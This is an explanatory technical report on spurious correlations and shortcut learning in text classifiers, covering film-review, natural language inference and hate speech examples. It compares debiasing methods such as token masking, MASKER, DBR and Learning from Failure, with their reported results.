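# Masking Spurious Tokens and Learning with Biased Committees: Two Ways to Debias Text Classifiers

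## What a spurious correlation does to a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as *positive* or *negative* for a film review, or *toxic* or *not toxic* for an online comment. It learns from examples that people have already labelled. Developers often start with a pretrained language model such as BERT, a neural network that has learned general patterns of English from a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means adjusting its parameters on the labelled examples. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over all those examples, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the label.

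That procedure does not distinguish words that justify a label from words that only co-occur with it. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but does not justify the label and may fail elsewhere. When a trained model relies on such an association, its decision rule is a *shortcut*. The terms are separate because a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model does not use.

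### One name in a thousand reviews

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple classifier on sentences from film reviews and examined the weight it gave each word. "Masterpiece" and "enjoyable" counted towards a positive label, as they should, but so did "Spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films had good reviews. The name of the action actor Steven Seagal counted more towards a negative label than the word "failure" did. Wang and Culotta consider a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label, so the correlation between a director's name and the label is spurious.

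Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Take 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, in which "Spielberg" occurs in 100 positive reviews and 10 negative ones:

| | Contains "Spielberg" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (500) | 100, bias-aligned | 400, neither |
| Negative (500) | 10, bias-conflicting | 490, neither |

The rule "Spielberg means positive" gives the right label on 100 of the 110 reviews that contain the name. Those 100 are *bias-aligned* examples, and the 10 negative reviews, which the rule mislabels, are *bias-conflicting*. The other 890 reviews are neither, because they don't contain the name.

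With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss on a review is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Before training, *p* is 0.5 for every review, so each has a loss of 0.69. Suppose the classifier changes only one thing and predicts "positive" with probability 10/11, about 0.91, whenever the name appears. The loss falls to 0.10 on each of the 100 bias-aligned reviews and rises to 2.40 on each of the 10 bias-conflicting reviews. The total over the 110 reviews falls from 76.2 to 33.5. Ordinary training minimizes only this total, so it pushes the classifier toward using the name even though predictions on the bias-conflicting reviews get much worse.

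Words that express sentiment, such as "masterpiece", also help the classifier predict the label, and the more they help, the less it gains from using the name "Spielberg". The gain rarely disappears, because counting the name as praise still lowers the loss as long as the other words leave some Spielberg reviews in doubt and most of those are positive. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) makes the complementary point that once a shallow rule gives the right output often enough, learning anything harder does little to lower the loss.

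In a neural network, a spurious correlation changes how the word itself is represented. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, and compared each word's nearest neighbours in the model's internal space before and after. "Movie" moved from near "film" and "music" to near "disappointing" and "flawed". In a similar experiment with toxic comments, "people" moved from near "women" and "citizens" to near "stupidity" and "idiots". A perfect correlation is an extreme case, but the researchers report that their main findings also hold for weaker ones.

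This problem may not show up in testing, because developers normally hold back part of the collected data as a test set, and that part contains the same correlations as the rest. Suppose a classifier follows the shortcut on the 110 reviews that mention Spielberg and labels the 890 others perfectly. (A real classifier would also use the other words in a review, so it might still label a scathing Spielberg review negative, even if it got a lukewarm one wrong.) On a fresh test set with the same proportions, it labels 990 of 1,000 reviews correctly. This 99% is its *in-distribution accuracy*, measured on data from the same source as the training data, and it looks excellent. Now suppose Spielberg makes a bad film, a scenario from Wang and Culotta, and the next 1,000 reviews include 10 positive and 100 negative ones that mention him. The same classifier now gets only 900 right. This 90% is its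 *out-of-distribution accuracy*, measured on data from a different source.

*Worst-group accuracy* reveals the problem before the bad film comes out. The evaluator groups the test examples by label and spurious attribute, here into the four cells of the table, computes the accuracy in each group and reports the lowest. For the imagined classifier, the lowest accuracy is 0% on both test sets, in the group of negative reviews that contain the name. Wang and Culotta took the idea of scoring such groups separately from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The evaluator has to know which attribute to group by.

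Spurious correlations can be less conspicuous than a famous name. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) gave current deep-learning classifiers only the stop words of each text, such as "the" and "of", and the classifiers still predicted the class significantly better than chance. The classifiers did not need these words to perform well in-domain, and relying on them could harm generalisation to other data. A developer who checked only in-distribution accuracy would have had no reason to suspect this reliance.

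### Negation in natural language inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (*entailment*), conflicts with it (*contradiction*) or does neither (*neutral*). MultiNLI (MNLI), the dataset that appears most often in this literature, has 392,702 training pairs from several genres of English. Its premises come from existing texts, and crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each, one per label. It has two test sets, a *matched* one from the same domains as the training data and a *mismatched* one from other domains.

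People who write three sentences per premise, quickly and for pay, tend to fall into habits, such as contradicting a sentence by negating it, which is the easiest way. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong indicators of contradiction. In SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are photo captions, "cat" also indicates contradiction, probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. In this report, an *artifact* is a token (a word or piece of a word, as the model receives it) that is highly predictive of a class in a dataset. An artifact is *authentic* if it is relevant to the class and *spurious* if it is not. Negation is relevant to contradiction in some pairs, but only in combination with the premise.

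Gururangan and colleagues tested how well a classifier could do using such habits alone. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without their premises. Nobody can do the task properly without the premises, yet fastText reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on matched MNLI, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always guessing the most frequent label. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the artifacts make no individual example incorrect and that the problem is the skewed distribution. The Spielberg reviews likewise have 1,000 correct labels but a misleading pattern across them.

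Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into examples that fastText had classified correctly (*Easy*) and the rest (*Hard*), and ran three strong models of the time on both parts. The best model, DIIN, scored 77.0% on all of matched MNLI, 87.6% on the Easy part and 64.1% on the Hard part. They concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't quite prove it, because pairs whose hypothesis reveals the answer may also be easier to reason about.

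Negation words are much more common in contradictions than in entailments. In the split of 206,175 training pairs that research on worst-group accuracy uses, *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) lists 11,158 contradictions with a negation word in the hypothesis (16% of all contradictions) and 1,521 such entailments (2% of all entailments). *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs that contain a negation word, which a "negation means contradiction" shortcut would mislabel as contradictions.

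*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports some contrary evidence from testing BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on MNLI examples with the premise removed. All three scored about 35%, no better than guessing the most frequent label, while an older type of network kept 45%. The paper's conclusion is that the newer models do not exploit the artifacts. That seems too generous. A model trained only on pairs may behave erratically on half a pair, and its behaviour there is a poor guide to how it handles a negation word when the premise is present.

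BERT had other shortcuts too. McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to expose reliance on three rules about sentence structure. The broadest rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. The second rule is that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, and the third is that it entails any of its complete grammatical constituents. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, 10,000 for each rule, and each rule gives the right answer on half of its pairs. The only labels are *entailment* and *non-entailment*, so chance accuracy is 50%.

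BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI in 2019, scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On the HANS pairs where the rules fail, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS overall, but their errors were spread evenly across both labels, so they were evidently not following the same rules. McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's failure mostly to the training data, in which they counted 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. That ratio is close to the one in the Spielberg reviews, but the feature here is a relation between two sentences, so no list of suspicious words would contain it.

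### Identity words in hate speech detection

When a hate speech classifier relies on a shortcut, its errors affect identifiable groups of people. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, report that a fine-tuned BERT classifier labelled the post "what have jews done to you?" as hateful. They measured how strongly each token is associated with the hateful class in data from four platforms (Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront). "White", "black", "jews", "women" and "jew" were among the ten most predictive tokens on average. These words appear in hateful posts because the posts name the groups they attack, but they are still spurious artifacts because naming a group is not a sign of hating it. Some slurs also name a group, but Ramponi and Tonelli class those as authentic rather than spurious.

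Accuracy is a poor measure here because hateful posts are rare. Only 1,688 of the 21,576 posts in the Reddit data are hateful, so a classifier that never flags anything is 92% accurate. Ramponi and Tonelli therefore use *macro F1*. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to the class that belong to it) and recall (the share of texts belonging to the class that are assigned to it). Macro F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The classifier that flags nothing has an F1 of 0 on hateful posts and 0.96 on the others, so its macro F1 is 0.48.

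To measure fairness, they use the *false positive rate on identity mentions*. This is the share of harmless texts mentioning a minority group that the classifier flags as hateful or toxic. Lower is better, but a classifier that flags nothing scores zero, so the rate means little without macro F1.

The standard large test of the same problem is CivilComments-WILDS, part of the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020). It contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. Crowd workers labeled each comment as toxic or not and marked which of eight identities it mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Training and test comments come from different articles. Pairing each identity with each toxicity label gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any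 of the 16 groups.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 92.2% average accuracy on the benchmark after ordinary training, but 56.0% on the worst group. Not all of this gap is due to identity words, because toxic comments are a minority in the data and DistilBERT did worse on them in general. Just drawing toxic and non-toxic comments equally often during training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points. The effect of identity words is easier to see in another of the benchmark's models, which was trained with the loss balanced between the two labels. It wrongly flagged 27.8% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 7.4% of those that mention Christians. Even this difference may be partly due to noisier labels for some groups, as the benchmark's paper notes.

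Later models have narrowed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy but not closed it. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports a gap a third to almost a half smaller than DistilBERT's. But *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), which defines its groups somewhat differently, still reports a lowest group accuracy of 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people.

One remedy, *masking*, replaces the suspected words in the training text with a single reserved token so that the classifier cannot tie them to a label. The other, *Learning with Biased Committees* (LWBC), was published for image classification. It trains a set of deliberately biased classifiers and gives the examples they get wrong more weight in training the main classifier.

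## Masking suspected tokens during training

In 2022, Ramponi and Tonelli proposed masking as a remedy for biased hate speech classifiers, and their results are still the best argument for it. They listed words that predict hate speech without being hateful, masked them throughout the training posts, fine-tuned BERT on the masked posts and tested it on unaltered ones. On average, this roughly halved the false positive rate on identity mentions but lowered macro F1 by one to two points.

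### Drawing up the list

The list starts from a score for how strongly a token goes with a class. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(*t*, *c*) = log₂ [ *p*(*t*, *c*) / (*p*(*t*) × *p*(*c*)) ]

In the running example of 1,000 film reviews, 110 contain "Spielberg", 100 of those are positive, and half of all reviews are positive. The PMI of "Spielberg" with the positive class is log₂(0.10 / (0.11 × 0.5)), or about 0.86. A score of 0 would mean that the word and the class are independent. A word that occurs only in positive reviews would score 1, the highest possible score here.

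PMI measures only association. If "masterpiece" occurred in 40 positive reviews and 4 negative ones, its PMI would also be 0.86, although it justifies the label and the director's name doesn't. Raw PMI also doesn't account for the amount of evidence, so a word that occurs in only one review, a positive one, gets the maximum score of 1.

Ramponi and Tonelli computed PMI with the hateful class separately on Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront. They scored tokens as BERT's tokenizer produces them, which means that an unfamiliar word counts as several pieces. They reweighted the scores to emphasise strong associations and set negative ones to zero, because negative PMI is unreliable in small datasets. Raw scores from different platforms aren't comparable, since the maximum depends on how rare the class is: about 4.2 on Twitter, where 5% of posts are hateful, but 3.1 on Stormfront, where 11% are.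 So they rescaled each platform's scores to run from 0 to 1, took a logarithm to reduce the skew, and averaged over the four platforms. (Their printed formula takes the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1, which can't be positive, yet they report scores of 0.33 and above. Presumably they added 1 first.)

Averaging lowers the rank of tokens specific to one platform. "RT", which marks a retweet, is the third most predictive token on Twitter but is not in the overall top ten. The top token in the averaged list is the plural ending "-s", which the tokenizer splits off words that are not in its vocabulary.

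Since PMI can't separate authentic artifacts from spurious ones, two people did it by hand for the 200 highest-scoring tokens. Both had a background in linguistics and language processing and had worked on hate speech with non-governmental organisations. For each token they saw five randomly chosen posts, and they judged whether it was potentially hateful and whether it related to a minority identity. That gives four groups:

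| | Related to a minority identity | Not related to one |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | slurs, including reclaimed ones | "hate", "kill", "idiots", swear words |
| Spurious | "muslim", "women", "gay" | "people", "country", "streets" |

The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was 0.69 when they worked separately and 0.83 after they discussed their differences. Some disagreements were slips, but others were real, and many of the ambiguous tokens were word pieces. Ramponi and Tonelli used only the spurious tokens on which both annotators agreed, of which 40 were related to identity and 82 were not.

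Kappa measures whether two people agree, and they can agree on something doubtful. The 82 non-identity tokens include "genocide", "murdered", "racism" and "leftist" alongside endings such as "-ing" and "-ed", but "genocide" very likely has some bearing on whether a post is hateful. The identity list looks much safer, though it includes "homo", which is harmless as part of "homophobia" but a slur on its own. PMI also describes a dataset rather than a model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) address this gap in *UNMASK* by checking whether a trained classifier uses the patterns that an automated search finds.

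### Why replace a word instead of deleting it

Deletion is the obvious alternative to masking, and researchers had used it as a baseline for years. But deleting a word doesn't change the skewed labels of the texts that contained it. If a developer deletes "Spielberg" from the 110 reviews, 100 of them are still positive, and many still contain other references to the director, such as "Steven" or the titles of his films. A classifier can still lower its loss by giving weight to those references, which new reviews will also contain.

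Now suppose the developer replaces the name with a reserved token. That token predicts the positive label exactly as well as the name did, so once the classifier uses it, also using the traces would lower the loss only a little more. The classifier still learns a shortcut, but the shortcut depends on a token that no real review contains, so it is useless after training.

This applies Ramponi and Tonelli's reasoning to the film reviews. They expected masking to keep the spurious words' predictive weight from shifting to neighbouring words. Their experiments compare the outcomes of masking and deletion but do not test this explanation, which they call a hypothesis. A direct test would measure how much weight the neighbouring words carry after each treatment.

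*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) had already found some evidence of a drawback to deletion. It trained BERT classifiers on posts from Gab and compared deletion with a penalty on the importance that the classifier gives to 25 group names. Deletion removed most of the bias, but the resulting classifier missed more hate speech than the one trained with the penalty.

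### Results on four platforms

The four datasets differ in size, with 74,491 posts from Twitter and 10,448 from Stormfront. Each contains between about 1,200 and 3,900 hateful posts. Ramponi and Tonelli chose datasets that had not been collected by keyword search, since searching for keywords would create artifacts of its own. They also removed duplicates, including 10,911 tweets. Some tweets had more than 100 copies, which would have distorted the PMI scores and put the same text in both the training and test sets.

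They trained BERT on each platform and tested it on all four, for four in-distribution and 12 out-of-distribution tests. Every figure is the average of three runs with different random seeds. The table below compares ordinary training with masking the 40 identity tokens. The first line of each cell is the false positive rate on identity mentions and the second is macro F1, both in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Twitter | Tested on Gab | Tested on Stormfront |
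|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 11.26 → 7.50<br>75.83 → 76.41 | 9.60 → 8.26<br>59.26 → 58.83 | 19.80 → 10.10<br>68.24 → 65.66 | 16.36 → 6.63<br>69.58 → 63.48 |
| Twitter | 29.87 → 12.55<br>60.61 → 57.72 | 11.01 → 5.36<br>68.83 → 66.72 | 41.72 → 24.14<br>65.95 → 65.07 | 40.17 → 11.59<br>67.68 → 63.13 |
| Gab | 29.15 → 15.01<br>64.51 → 65.55 | 10.04 → 3.20<br>61.12 → 60.17 | 31.41 → 13.64<br>71.29 → 69.72 | 37.68 → 13.04<br>67.66 → 66.64 |
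| Stormfront | 17.89 → 14.43<br>60.20 → 57.81 | 5.58 → 4.32<br>58.22 → 57.33 | 25.56 → 18.28<br>64.76 → 62.97 | 15.73 → 9.94<br>78.33 → 76.39 |

Masking lowered the false positive rate in all 16 tests. After ordinary training on Twitter, BERT wrongly flagged 40.17% of the harmless Stormfront posts that mention a minority group, and masking cut that to 11.59%. Macro F1 fell from 67.68 to 63.13, one of the larger losses in the table. The trade-off was much better for the classifier trained on Gab, whose false positive rate on the same posts fell from 37.68% to 13.04% while its F1 fell by about one point.

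F1 rose in only two tests, both on Reddit posts. It rose by 0.6 points for the classifier trained on Reddit and by 1.0 for the one trained on Gab. Each figure is based on three runs, so gains this small may well be due to chance. The same is true of the smallest improvements in the false positive rate, such as the one for the classifier trained on Reddit and tested on Twitter.

Ramponi and Tonelli also tried deletion, both treatments on the non-identity tokens, and a method called filtering, which trains only on the third of the examples whose predicted probabilities fluctuate most during ordinary training. Their averages were:

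| Training | In-distribution false positive rate | Out-of-distribution false positive rate | In-distribution F1 | Out-of-distribution F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.35 | 23.62 | 73.57 | 63.98 |
| Filtering | 18.52 | 25.96 | 71.45 | 62.85 |
| Deleting identity tokens | 13.34 | 17.20 | 72.00 | 62.61 |
| Masking identity tokens | 9.11 | 11.80 | 72.31 | 62.03 |
| Deleting non-identity tokens | 17.99 | 25.63 | 72.67 | 63.90 |
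| Masking non-identity tokens | 16.53 | 23.16 | 72.83 | 63.90 |

Filtering had worked well on other language tasks, but here it did worse than ordinary training on all four averages. Keeping a quarter or a half of the examples instead of a third did not fix this.

Masking identity tokens gave a lower false positive rate than deleting them in all 16 tests, but deletion had the higher F1 in 10 of them. For the classifier trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, deletion kept F1 at 66.95 while cutting the false positive rate to 21.74%. A developer who can't accept a four-point loss in F1 might reasonably prefer deletion in that case.

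Ramponi and Tonelli expected that removing non-identity tokens such as "people" and "streets" would help a classifier carry over to other platforms. But masking them raised F1 in five of the 12 out-of-distribution tests, lowered it in seven, and barely changed the average. Given which words are on that list, the result is little evidence of whether masking truly irrelevant words would help.

One pattern in these results is relevant to the explanation for masking's advantage, though Ramponi and Tonelli don't discuss it. If deletion shifts predictive weight to the remaining words, deleting the non-identity tokens should shift some of it to the identity words. This seems to have happened to the classifier trained on Twitter. Deleting non-identity tokens raised its false positive rate on identity mentions in all four tests, including from 40.17% to 54.24% on Stormfront, while masking the same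 tokens lowered the rate slightly in all four. The classifiers trained on the other platforms don't show this consistent pattern, so I consider it only a hint.

F1 falls because Ramponi and Tonelli define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, so a classifier has to detect which group a post is about, even though naming a group doesn't by itself make a post hateful. They argue that the lower score is closer to the real performance of a fairer model. That would be more convincing if relying on group names stopped working somewhere in their tests. They selected these words because the words predict hate on all four platforms, so a classifier that relies on them keeps its advantage when it is tested on a different platform.

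The false positive rate may also have fallen because the classifier flags fewer posts of every kind. During training, the classifier may learn to rely partly on the reserved token as evidence of hate, and no test post contains that token. Recall on hateful posts would show how much of the improvement comes from this, but Ramponi and Tonelli report only macro F1 and the false positive rate. They also measured that rate on posts containing the same identity words they had masked. They chose those words using training posts from all four platforms, so the "other" platforms were not entirely new to the method.

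A single fairness measure can also be misleading. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested six other debiasing methods on BERT, and none improved every fairness measure. For example, adding copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped made predictions about race much less sensitive to which group a comment named, but widened the gap in false positive rates between groups.

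BERT is an old model, but the fault that masking addresses persists. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services still relied disproportionately on identity words and so flagged harmless posts. Large language models that classify posts from a prompt have a somewhat different problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four of them 421 sentence templates in which only the name of the group changed. Differences between groups in false positives largely disappeared, but two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups. One model failed to flag "I really can't stand women like you", and the models' explanations often described such statements as personal dislike of an individual. Masking offers little help with this error, because the models give the identity word too little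 weight, and a developer who only prompts a model has no labelled training posts to mask.

### Masking names

Names of people and places are another natural target for masking, because a program can find them without anyone judging each one. González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, studied a RoBERTa classifier that separated true from false tweets about COVID-19. The classifier scored 98.41% macro F1 on its own dataset while giving weight to web addresses and to names such as "Rwanda". They removed links, hashtags, emoticons and user names, and replaced each named entity with a token for its category (person, organisation, location or miscellaneous).

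With each of three datasets serving in turn as the training set, the clean-up raised F1 on the other two by 66% on average, evidently in relative terms, without a significant loss on the original data. This large gain comes from the whole clean-up, so the average doesn't separate the effect of replacing names from that of removing links and hashtags. Unlike in Ramponi and Tonelli's method, the classifier also receives the category tokens at prediction time, so it can keep using whatever it has learned about them.

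*KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that masking people's names hurt a RoBERTa classifier trained to judge how clearly politicians answer interview questions. Macro F1 fell from 0.585 to 0.570 with one masking method and to 0.566 with another. Names help a reader follow who is being discussed from question to answer, and masking can remove that information. The test did not include interviews from other sources, where masking would have had the best chance of helping.

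### MASKER: predicting the hidden word

Both kinds of loss are reasons to try a softer approach, in which the classifier still sees the suspected words but learns not to depend on them. *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) does this for classifiers that rely on a few keywords. It first fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way, then takes as keywords the tokens to which the model pays most attention, without sorting them into authentic and spurious. It selects ten times as many keywords as there are classes, with no quota for any one class.

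Training then combines three losses:

*L* = *L*(classification) + λ₁ *L*(reconstruction) + λ₂ *L*(entropy)

The first is the usual loss on the unmasked text. For the second, the method hides each keyword with probability 0.5, and the model predicts the missing word from the rest of the text. For the third, the method hides each non-keyword with probability 0.9 and penalises the model unless it spreads its prediction evenly over the classes, since a few keywords without context should not be enough to determine the class. In the tests on new domains, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ were 0.001 and 0.0001.

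The reconstruction loss matters, because adding masked copies of the texts and their labels to the training data without it did worse. This is some evidence against plain masking, although the version tested differs somewhat from Ramponi and Tonelli's method, which replaces the original texts and masks only words that people have judged spurious.

Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, gives a theoretical reason why predicting hidden words should help. Let *X*₁ be a spurious word, *X*₂ its context, *Y* the label, and Π the probabilities that a perfect model assigns to the hidden word given its context. Suppose that the context fully determines the label. Π already contains everything the context reveals about the word, so once Π is known, the word and the context are independent. The label depends only on the context, so the word and the label are then independent too.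 It follows that the word can't carry more information about the label than Π does:

*I*(Π; *Y*) ≥ *I*(*X*₁; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the average of PMI over all combinations of values. A classifier can therefore replace the spurious word with a guess based on context and lose nothing. Chiang also proves that some method can learn from this guess about as fast as from the word itself. In a simulation where the spurious feature was right 96% of the time, a small two-layer network with a 500-valued context needed 1,953 training steps to stop making errors, but only 857 if it had first been trained to predict the spurious feature.

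The theorem also implies a risk, because if context can stand in for a hidden word, it can also carry that word's bias. Ramponi and Tonelli had the same worry about deleting words. This does no harm in the theory because Chiang assumes that context determines the label, but that isn't always true of real reviews and posts.

In Moon and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on food reviews improved from 67.6% to 80.0% on film reviews from the SST-2 dataset and from 77.3% to 85.6% on film reviews from IMDB. Its accuracy on food reviews stayed at 96.5%. Most other gains were between one and three points. Accuracy in the original domain usually stayed the same or fell by a few tenths of a point. The largest drop was 0.8 points, for a different pretrained model, ALBERT, on IMDB.

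Moon and colleagues' biggest success suggests that choosing the right keywords isn't crucial, though they say it is. When a classifier was trained on food reviews and tested on SST-2, the reconstruction loss alone raised accuracy to 78.8% with randomly chosen keywords and to 75.6% with attention-based ones. Much of that gain seems to come from practice in using context, whichever words are hidden. The choice did matter in the other direction, where a classifier trained on SST-2 and tested on food reviews reached 90.1% with attention-based keywords and 78.0% with random ones.

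### DBR: the same prediction with and without the words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) use a more direct method in *DBR*. Divergence-Based Regularization gives the model each text twice, once whole and once with its most influential words masked, and penalises differences between the two predictions. It works in four steps.

1. Fine-tune BERT in the ordinary way. For each training example, use integrated gradients to find the three tokens that contribute most to the prediction of the correct label. This technique starts from an all-zero input, moves in small steps to the real one, and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each token along the way.
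2. Train a small bias-only model to predict the label from those three tokens.
3. Turn that model's confidence into a masking probability. Confidence here means the variance of the predicted class probabilities, rescaled within each batch of examples to run from 0 to 1.
4. Train the main classifier, masking the three tokens with that probability and drawing afresh in each pass through the data.

In the third step, the variance is 0 when the three class probabilities are equal and 0.33 when one class has a probability of 1. If a batch contains both extremes, an example with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16 and a masking probability of 0.49.

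The loss in the last step is

*L* = *L*(CE)(*F*(*x*), *y*) + λ JSD(*p*(masked), *p*(original))

where *L*(CE) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unmasked text. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. To compute it, take the average *m* of the two distributions, measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from *m*, and average the results:

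JSD(*p*₁, *p*₂) = ½ KL(*p*₁ ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*p*₂ ‖ *m*), with KL(*p* ‖ *m*) = Σ *p*(*k*) ln [*p*(*k*) / *m*(*k*)]

Suppose a classifier gives a contradiction example the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, with the correct label first, but 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 when "never" is masked. The cross-entropy loss is 0.11. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.15, and with the λ of 1.5 that Li and colleagues used for MNLI, the penalty is 0.22, so most of the loss on this example comes from the classifier's dependence on "never".

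Li and colleagues tested DBR on three tasks, each with in-domain data and harder data from elsewhere. For MNLI the harder sets were HANS and the Hard examples of Gururangan and colleagues. FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim, and its two Symmetric sets consist of pairs altered to defeat shortcuts. QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates, and PAWS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

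| Test set | BERT, ordinary training | DBR, always masking | DBR, masking by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| MNLI Hard | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Symmetric 1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| Symmetric 2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

Masking by probability beat constant masking on every test set and lowered in-domain scores by at most 0.3 points. DBR also gained 6.2 points on HANS, where the shortcut is word overlap. It chooses which tokens to mask in each example instead of using a fixed list, so it can break up an overlap by masking a shared word.

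The gains are modest. On PAWS, 41.8% is worse than random guessing, and an older method that gives less weight to easy examples reached 57.4%, though its accuracy on QQP dropped to 85.2%. Li and colleagues claim the best result on HANS among the methods they compare, but they report 68.7% for another method, which is 0.1 points higher, though that method's in-domain accuracy was only 81.8%.

DBR's masking probability also doesn't distinguish spurious words from words that should determine the label. It rises whenever a few words are enough to predict the label confidently. Li and colleagues introduced it partly to avoid constantly masking meaningful words, such as "excellent" in a film review. But a model given only the three most influential words of a glowing review, including "excellent", will be very confident, so DBR would mask "excellent" more often than most words.

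This does less harm in the tasks Li and colleagues chose. All three involve judging the relation between two texts, and three words are seldom a legitimate basis for that judgment. In sentiment analysis or hate speech detection, a single word is often a legitimate basis for the label, but they did not test DBR on either task.

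## Up-weighting the examples a committee of biased classifiers gets wrong

Masking needs either a list of suspected words or a rule for finding them, and either can include the wrong ones. Some shortcuts, such as word overlap between two sentences, are not individual words.

Alternatively, the developer can debias a classifier without knowing what the shortcut is. They train an auxiliary model that relies on the shortcut as heavily as possible, find the training examples it gets wrong, and give those examples more weight when training the main classifier. This still assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real task.

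### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (LfF; Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) based its method on an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Each digit was paired with a colour, and 99% of its training pictures had that colour. A network trained on these pictures to name the digit scored 50.34% on test pictures in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.41% for a network trained without the correlation. But the correlation did not harm a network trained on the same biased pictures to name the colour, which scored 99.97%.

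Nam and colleagues concluded that a spurious attribute does harm only when it is easier to learn than the target. In the harmful cases, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose before it fell. Examples that a model gets wrong early in training are therefore more likely to be bias-conflicting.

LfF trains two networks side by side. The auxiliary model uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy:

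GCE(*p*) = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*, with *q* = 0.7

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. As *q* approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss, −ln *p*. The gradient, which determines how strongly an example changes the model, is the usual gradient multiplied by *p*^*q*. This factor barely reduces the influence of examples the model already gets right, but removes most of the influence of those it gets wrong.

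In the running example, ordinary training on the name alone led to a probability of 10/11 for "positive" whenever "Spielberg" appeared. At that probability, generalised cross-entropy would keep 94% of the usual influence of the 100 bias-aligned reviews but only 19% of that of the 10 bias-conflicting ones, so the model would keep moving towards the shortcut. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives odds of 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150 to 1, for "positive", compared with 10 to 1 under ordinary training.

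The main classifier uses the ordinary loss, but with each example weighted by its relative difficulty:

*W*(*x*) = *L*(auxiliary) / [*L*(auxiliary) + *L*(main)]

Both terms on the right are cross-entropy losses on the same example. The weight is close to 1 when the auxiliary model's loss is much higher than the main classifier's, and close to 0 when it is much lower.

LfF worked well on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces in which most blond people are women. On bias-conflicting images, it raised accuracy at recognising blond hair from 52.52% to 81.24%. Accuracy at recognising heavy make-up, which is also correlated with gender, rose less, from 33.75% to 45.48%.

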